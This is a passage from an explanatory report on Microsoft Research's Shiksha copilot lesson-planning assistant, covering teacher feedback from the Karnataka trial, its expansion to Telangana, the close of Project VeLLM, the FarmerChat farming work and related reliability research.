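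In interviews, teachers praised the local examples. One science plan used the salty air of coastal Karnataka to explain rusting. Teachers also liked activities that needed no equipment, such as one in which pupils clap when they hear a consonant and tap their heads for a vowel. A social science teacher said that lessons had become less one-sided and that pupils were more involved.

Their complaints were specific:

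- **No pictures.** The plans were all text, and the accompanying slides had little to look at either. A mathematics teacher struggled with a plan on parallelograms that had no drawings. Teachers still had to search for images and videos online, where many videos had advertisements or did not match the syllabus. The government already had suitable material, some of it made by teachers, but the platform did not include it.
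- **"Beginner" material that was too hard.** A grade 6 mathematics teacher said that it required number skills her or his pupils were still learning. The model had no information about individual classes.
- **Examples from unfamiliar districts.** The system drew on the whole state, so a place that meant something to pupils on the coast could mean nothing inland. A few teachers also wanted more national and international examples.
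- **Too few staff.** One teacher described a school where three teachers handled seven classes. A good activity is of limited use if nobody is free to run it.

Some curators also criticised the repetition of treasure hunts and matching exercises, but teachers generally did not mind and varied them.

Better software could fix the missing pictures fairly easily. The difficulty levels are harder to fix, because someone would have to tell the system what each class can do, which the teacher already knows. One mathematics teacher said of AI, "it doesn't know the background of my students".

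The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more. Teachers and mentors said any benefit to pupils would depend on how well teachers used the plans. More activities in class might improve learning, but the trial has no test results or classroom observations to show it.

### Reliance on AI and the answers nobody checked

Teachers' trust in educational AI hardly changed over three months with the assistant, rising from 5.41 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their trust was already high at the start, even though more than 43% of them had never used ChatGPT, so little of it came from experience with such tools.

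This average score cannot show whether teachers trusted the right answers. The questionnaire mixed general confidence with willingness to use AI, and the researchers did not test whether teachers could tell a sound plan from a faulty one.

Some teachers worried about relying on AI too much. One experienced teacher joked that she might "stop thinking about the topics" because answers came so quickly. This is a serious concern in lesson planning, because teachers come to understand a topic partly by working out how to explain it. But much of the writing that the assistant replaced was copying, which involves little thought. The trial was too short to show whether teachers lost the habit of thinking lessons through.

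More teachers were also using other chatbots, which did not draw on curated plans. By the second survey, only 11% had never used ChatGPT. Of the 119 teachers who had used neither ChatGPT nor Meta AI before the trial, 107 had since tried at least one. Both tools were spreading anyway, so the trial may not have caused the increase.

Shiksha copilot's own chatbots also gave answers that no curator had reviewed. Power users held 111 conversations in Lesson Chat and 82 in Edu Chat, little more than one per user on average. Some preferred Lesson Chat to Meta AI because they did not have to explain the lesson first. Test questions were by far the most common request. One teacher got questions for a classroom game in under five minutes, a job that usually took over an hour.

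Dennison and colleagues sorted the chat queries by topic but reported no measure of accuracy for the answers or for the 211 question papers that teachers generated in the final month. Curators had often found errors in the answer options of the English plans' multiple-choice questions. In the chats and question papers, only the teacher could catch such mistakes before they reached the class.

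## Expansion to Telangana and work beyond schools, 2025 to 2026

Shiksha copilot has since spread to neighbouring Telangana, where by October 2026 the team was testing it with about 30,000 teachers, nearly 29 times as many as in the Karnataka trial. Microsoft had closed Project VeLLM by then. The team does not appear to have published any results from Telangana. Outside education, the project's clearest product is a set of additions to another organisation's farming assistant.

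### From Karnataka to Telangana

Telangana's officials were interested in Shiksha copilot before the Karnataka trial had produced any results. On 30 January 2025, in the trial's second month, a team led by Yogita Rana, secretary of the state's education department, spent a day in Bengaluru. Akula (2025), in *Soon AI tool to be used to enhance Telangana govt teachers training*, writes that they went to study the assistant, but the only meeting the article describes was with a different organisation, the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that promotes digital tools in education. The officials discussed basic reading and arithmetic, personalised learning and teacher training, and began work on a joint plan with EkStep. The visit does not show that they had decided to adopt Shiksha copilot.

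Two weeks later the state announced a partnership with Microsoft itself. Telangana Today's *Telangana, Microsoft join hands to strengthen AI education* (2025) lists AI lessons for 50,000 pupils in 500 government schools and AI training for 50,000 government officials. These programmes teach people about AI and do not include Shiksha copilot.

Ganu gives the clearest statement that Telangana uses the assistant. Her current Microsoft Research biography describes it as deployed for secondary and higher secondary teachers in government schools across the state. The figure of 30,000 comes from *Cornell study finds AI lesson planner saved teachers time*, which cites Cornell University's news service and calls the work a test. The two descriptions may both be right, since a state can introduce a tool while researchers study it. But it is unclear whether the figure counts teachers who have an account,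 have had training, or use the assistant every week. This matters because most of the teachers who made plans in Karnataka did so on only one day.

The move probably brought in older pupils. The Karnataka trial covered grades 5 to 10, while "secondary and higher secondary" in India usually means grades 9 to 12. If Ganu uses the terms in that sense, the assistant now needs textbooks for grades 11 and 12, and curators who know the subjects at that level.

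Telangana also has its own textbooks, and its main language is Telugu. Neither Ganu's biography nor the October report specifies whether teachers receive plans in Telugu. If they do, curators may have to correct the terminology, as they did in Kannada. Translation models have improved since then, but a good score on general translation tests would not show that a mathematics plan uses the terms in Telangana's textbooks.

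It is also unclear who reviews the plans. As a programme grows, curation takes less work per teacher, because a curator checks a plan once and any number of teachers can copy it. But an error the curator misses also reaches more classes. Teachers in Karnataka made about 5,540 copies from what were apparently 991 curated plans, or five to six copies of each. If 30,000 teachers copied plans at the same rate from a collection of the same size, each plan would have about 160 copies. A wrong answer in a test question could reach 160 classes, so it would be sensible to have a second curator check each plan.

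Support for teachers does not become cheaper in the same way. Each mentor in Karnataka supported about 250 teachers, and Telangana would need 120 mentors at that ratio. The programme may be relying on the education department's staff or giving each teacher less help.

The Sikshana Foundation paid for the Karnataka trial with grants, Dennison and colleagues report, but there is no public sign that it is paying in Telangana. The foundation's *Annual Report 2024*, which covers 2024–25, lists Shiksha copilot only under Karnataka. The foundation worked in 419 Telangana schools that year, but on a separate programme of motivation and basic skills for pupils. Whether the state, Microsoft or a donor now pays matters for the assistant's future, because each new plan and chatbot answer costs money and grants run out.

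### The end of VeLLM and the release of its code

Microsoft Research now says on VeLLM's project page that the project "has reached its conclusion" and that it keeps the page as an archive, but it gives no date or reason. Microsoft was still describing VeLLM as a working platform in November 2025. The page's record shows that it was created in June 2023 and last changed on 24 June 2026, so the project had ended by that day at the latest. The assistant remained in use after the project closed, with the Telangana test still running in October 2026.

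This is close to what Ganu called graduation in 2020, since VeLLM left behind open-source software. Microsoft has published Shiksha copilot's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The project's code repository includes:

- the software that reads textbooks and prepares them for search;
- the programs that write lesson plans and question papers;
- both chatbots and the website that teachers use;
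- tools for training and testing a translation model.

Another state could therefore adapt the system without starting from scratch. It would still need its own textbooks in the index, curators to check the content, servers and a budget for the language model. Microsoft calls the software a research prototype, not extensively tested for everyday use. Microsoft has tested it mainly in English and describes support for other languages as experimental. The published version uses GPT-4o, as the Karnataka trial did. A newer model would probably write better plans, but someone would have to measure its error rates, because those from Karnataka would not apply.

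In the published design, Lesson Chat draws on the curated textbook material, while Edu Chat searches the web with Microsoft's Bing, a difference teachers may not notice. An Edu Chat answer may therefore be up to date but still disagree with the syllabus or come from a poor website. Telling teachers where each answer came from would help them decide how carefully to check it.

The repository's privacy statement is hard to reconcile with the trial. It says the system stores no personal information and no content that teachers edit, and that its monitoring does not track individual users. Yet the trial's researchers counted how many plans each teacher made, recorded which ones they had edited and sorted their chat queries by topic. The trial may have used a version that logged more, and teachers may have consented to this. But a state that adopts the code should not assume the statement describes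 its own installation, especially since teachers' data has already leaked from the government's Diksha app.

It is uncertain who runs the Karnataka service today. Sikshana ran the trial, and in its annual report it describes itself as the developer, "in association with Microsoft Research", and counts 1,095 teachers, slightly more than the 1,043 in the study. Shiksha copilot is not among the four school programmes on Sikshana Foundation's home page in late 2026. The page also leaves out the spoken English course from the same annual report, so the omission is not evidence that the service has closed. Teachers need to know who is responsible because, although Microsoft promises to update the public code if users report harmful behaviour, someone in Karnataka would have to install the update and correct the plans already in the database.

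### What became of the wider promise

VeLLM was supposed to serve several fields from one platform. In December 2023, according to Hasgeek's *The Fifth Elephant 2023 Winter* (2023), the page of a technology conference in India, the team was already working with partners in agriculture and health care. The results in each field are very uneven:

| Field | What exists | Known link to VeLLM | Measured result |
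|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Shiksha copilot | Its first product | Teachers reported saving two hours a week; no test of pupils' learning |
| Farming | Additions to FarmerChat, through Project Gecko | Microsoft calls VeLLM the foundation of Gecko | Studies with more than 130 farmers; improvements reported without figures |
| Health care | A tool for rural health workers and a model for chest X-rays | None established | First place for the X-ray model in one technical challenge |
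| Public services | No VeLLM assistant on record | None established | None |

### Project Gecko and advice for farmers

Project Gecko is a joint effort by Microsoft's research laboratories in India and Kenya and a Microsoft Research group in the United States. It adapts AI to languages and places where most models work poorly, starting with small farms. Its main partner is Digital Green, a non-profit that began as a project at Microsoft Research India. Digital Green provides FarmerChat, an assistant that answers spoken or typed questions from farmers and the extension workers who advise them.

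FarmerChat is Digital Green's product, and Microsoft is only one of its partners. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes FarmerChat's part in a separate initiative, in which Digital Green worked with Karya, Gooey.ai and Gramvaani. A good result for FarmerChat would therefore not necessarily count as one for VeLLM.

Shiksha copilot relies on textbooks, but much farming knowledge is shared through speech and demonstration, so Gecko draws on videos. Digital Green has collected more than 10,000 videos made for farmers, in over 40 languages and dialects, which are updated with help from farmers, extension workers and researchers. These videos were of limited use to someone with an urgent question, who might have to watch for half an hour to find two useful minutes.

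Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, published in November 2025, explains how the MMCTAgent system deals with this. It splits a question into smaller parts and searches the videos' speech, pictures and transcripts for relevant material. It then writes an answer, which a component called a critic checks. The farmer receives text, speech and a video that starts at the relevant moment. In Ganu's example, a user skips to 3 minutes 50 seconds in a 30-minute video and watches for about two minutes. A farmer in Nyeri County, Kenya, might read the answer in English and hear it in Kikuyu.

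Language causes some of the same problems as in Karnataka. Ganu points out that farming terms can change from one district to the next. Existing speech recognition barely covered several of the Kenyan languages. The team used 3,000 hours of recordings from Kenyan partners to improve its models and extended them to six languages, including Swahili, Kikuyu and Somali. It also works with small language models of a few billion parameters, which need less computing power and are easier to adapt to one subject.

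The two safeguards, the chosen videos and the critic, should help, but neither guarantees a correct answer. Advice in a trusted video may be right for one soil or season and wrong for another. The critic is software and can miss errors, as an automatic check in Karnataka did when it let through lesson plans that broke off early. Microsoft does not report how often the critic catches mistakes.

Errors in an assistant's answers matter more on a farm than in a school. A teacher knows the subject and can leave out a doubtful activity, but a farmer who acts on an answer directly has no curator or teacher to catch an error, and a wrong pesticide dose can destroy a season's crop. Lakshmi Devi, a farmer in the Indian state of Bihar, told Microsoft that she used to ask neighbours and fertiliser dealers without knowing whether they were right. She now follows FarmerChat's advice and reports better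 results in her fields. The app may well be an improvement on a dealer who profits from selling fertiliser.

Microsoft Research reports in an article that, in field studies in Kenya and India, the farming assistant gave better answers, was easier to use and earned more trust than leading general models. It gives no scores and does not explain who judged the answers or how. Greater trust is useful only if the answers are reliable. In the same article, Microsoft Research credits Shiksha copilot with improving "educational outcomes in rural India", which the Karnataka trial did not measure, so the claims about farming also need supporting figures. A study comparing yields or losses on farms with and without the assistant would provide much stronger evidence. In response to the more than 130 farmers who took part, the team added clarifying questions and made the answers more practical.

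### Playbooks for other developers

Gecko also tested whether other teams could repeat VeLLM's approach. Microsoft Research's *Project Gecko* lists three guides, called playbooks. Paza covers speech recognition where recordings and computing power are scarce. Vibhasha covers language-model applications for several languages and cultures, including which features to translate and how. Atlas draws on the Gecko fieldwork and covers how to design, deploy and evaluate AI in different cultural settings.

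The team has published measurements alongside the guides. PazaBench compares 53 speech and language models on 61 African languages, and Vibhasha comes with a survey of 242 datasets for testing models in 220 languages. These may be more useful to other developers than a single app, because they let a team check whether a model handles its users' language before building anything. But a benchmark measures only the model, and an assistant can still fail because its source is out of date or its users have no time to check it. The playbooks will have succeeded if a team outside Microsoft uses one to build something that works, but the project has not yet reported such a case.

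### Health care and public services

The work beyond schools includes two health care projects, though neither has an established link to VeLLM. Microsoft describes one as a tool that answers rural health workers' spoken questions in their everyday languages, on topics from childbirth to chronic disease. The other, listed in Ganu's biography, is Rad-Phi4-Vision-CXR, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. It ranked first in a challenge on ReXrank, a public ranking of such models run by a Harvard Medical School laboratory. The ranking uses stored images, so it does not show whether the model helps doctors make better decisions or improves patients' health. The biography lists the model under deployments but does not name a hospital that uses it.

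VeLLM's project page does not list an assistant for public services. It does not mention Jugalbandi, a chatbot that helps people in India find government programmes. Jugalbandi appeared in 2023 and used Microsoft technology, but that does not make it part of the project.

### Ganu's current research on reliability

Ganu is now a director of research engineering at the laboratory, and much of her current work addresses faults found in deployed assistants. One example is PromptWizard, a system that improves prompts automatically. Prompt optimisation software tries different versions of the instructions on sample tasks, scores the results and keeps the best versions. For Shiksha copilot, the natural samples would be the learning objectives that curators corrected. The scoring would need care, because rewarding complete, well-formatted plans would favour instructions that produce them even when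 the physics is wrong.

She also works on models that interpret images. Do You See Me is a diagnostic benchmark that shows where a model goes wrong as well as how often. A model that gives the wrong answer about a diagram may have reasoned badly or misread the diagram, and these faults need different remedies. Teachers in Karnataka complained that their plans had no pictures. If the assistant starts to use textbook diagrams, it will have to read them correctly, and a curator who sees only the finished text could easily miss that the model had mistaken one angle for another. FarmerChat already faces this problem because it takes part of its advice from video.

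Ganu's group is also developing ways to test the safety of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with less human supervision than a lesson-planning assistant.
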